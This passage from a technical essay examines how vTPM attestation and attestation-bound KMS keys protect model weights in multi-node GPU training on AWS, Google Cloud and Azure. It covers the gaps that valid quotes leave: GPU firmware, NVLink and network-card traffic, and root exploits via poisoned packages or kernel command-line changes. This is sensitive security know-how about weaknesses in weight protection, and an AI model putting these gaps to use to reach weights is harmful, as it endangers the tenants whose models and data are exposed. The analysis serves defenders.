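The difference comes from making the keys depend on the measurements. A vTPM that only records them doesn't stop any of the five.

In the first design, a thief can't use stolen credentials to decrypt the checkpoints because KMS encrypts its reply to a key that only the attested node holds, as AWS describes. The thief may still be able to download the encrypted checkpoints, or delete them if the node's role permits it, so the tenant needs backups that this role can't access. The tenant should also check the whole key policy for any other entry that lets the same role decrypt without an attestation document, since the thief could use that entry instead.

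One extra option on the kernel command line can make Linux start a root shell instead of its normal startup program. The 64-node design detects such a change through PCR 12, or through PCR 4 if somebody changed the options inside the boot binary. Google's automatic comparison does not include the register that records the command line.

The root exploit is probably the most likely of the five. Suppose a poisoned Python package gets into the training program and uses a driver flaw like the one from May 2025 to become root. It can then read the weights and the current data key from memory, while the node's quotes still show A. The package was in the approved image, so attestation only confirms that the node is running what the tenant built.

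The read-only image helps a little after such an attack. If the intruder came in over the network, a restart removes anything they installed, so they have to break in again, and restarting on a patched image removes the vulnerability they used. While the job is running, limits on outgoing traffic may help more, because a full copy of the weights can be hundreds of gigabytes.

A virtual TPM does not protect against a hostile cloud operator, who can read ordinary memory and forge the TPM's evidence. A tenant worried about this needs a stronger approach, such as a confidential VM.

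### What 64 valid quotes leave out

Each node's quote covers only that node's boot. It doesn't cover the firmware on the GPUs, so altered firmware could read the weights while all 64 quotes looked normal. GPUs with a confidential mode can report on their firmware, but the only machines Microsoft lists with such GPUs aren't part of its ND training range.

The quote also omits the network cards and NVLink connections that carry the model's data between machines, since no node's boot record covers them. Google Cloud's *Create an AI-optimized instance with A4X Max* describes nodes with four GPUs each and eight network cards for fast traffic between groups of nodes. NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in each group of 18 nodes, and a full block contains up to 450 nodes.

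A quote also doesn't show which other machines a node is exchanging data with. This is a serious gap in training because one bad node could copy the weights or corrupt the model. The tenant can reduce the risk by storing a shared cluster secret under the same KMS policy as the checkpoint keys. Nodes would use the secret to authenticate each other, and a machine that failed attestation could not join. This works for ordinary network connections, but protecting traffic over NVLink, or between network cards that access memory directly, would still depend mostly on how well the operator separates its customers.

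Kubernetes settings are a poor substitute for this check. According to Microsoft, AKS lets a tenant restrict a job to nodes with the label "TrustedLaunch". The label describes the node's configuration, so a node that failed its boot attestation could still have it.

Repeating the attestation at each checkpoint doesn't fill these gaps, since the boot values normally stay the same. It does let the tenant cut off an image by removing it from the policy, because a node still running that image would get no more keys.

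### Developers who train on several clouds

The largest AI developers have to solve this on more than one cloud. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company with partnerships across AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Anthropic trains and runs models on AWS's Trainium and Inferentia chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs (AI chips unrelated to TPMs). In October 2025, OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to add other chips to its NVIDIA fleet from 2026.

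elsiejang1 argues that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in, and notes that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. The argument applies to vTPMs as well. A developer that copies the same checkpoint to three clouds could run one key server for all of them, but the server would have to accept three kinds of evidence: documents signed by AWS's hypervisor, quotes signed with keys from Google's API, and quotes under Microsoft's certificate chain. A mistake in any one of these checks would expose the same weights.

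AWS presents its instance attestation as an answer to this kind of demand. *re:Invent 2025*, a machine-translated transcript of a talk by AWS product managers, describes customers who want to run AI on GPUs and other accelerators and to release model weights only to the right isolated machine. The speakers name mostly payment and cryptocurrency companies, such as Visa, Mastercard and Coinbase, as adopters of the older Nitro Enclaves. The talk is a seller's account of what customers want, so it is weak evidence of how many AI developers make their checkpoint keys depend on attestation. Anyone who licenses data or weights to a developer should ask the developer whether it does this and which PCRs the key policy checks.
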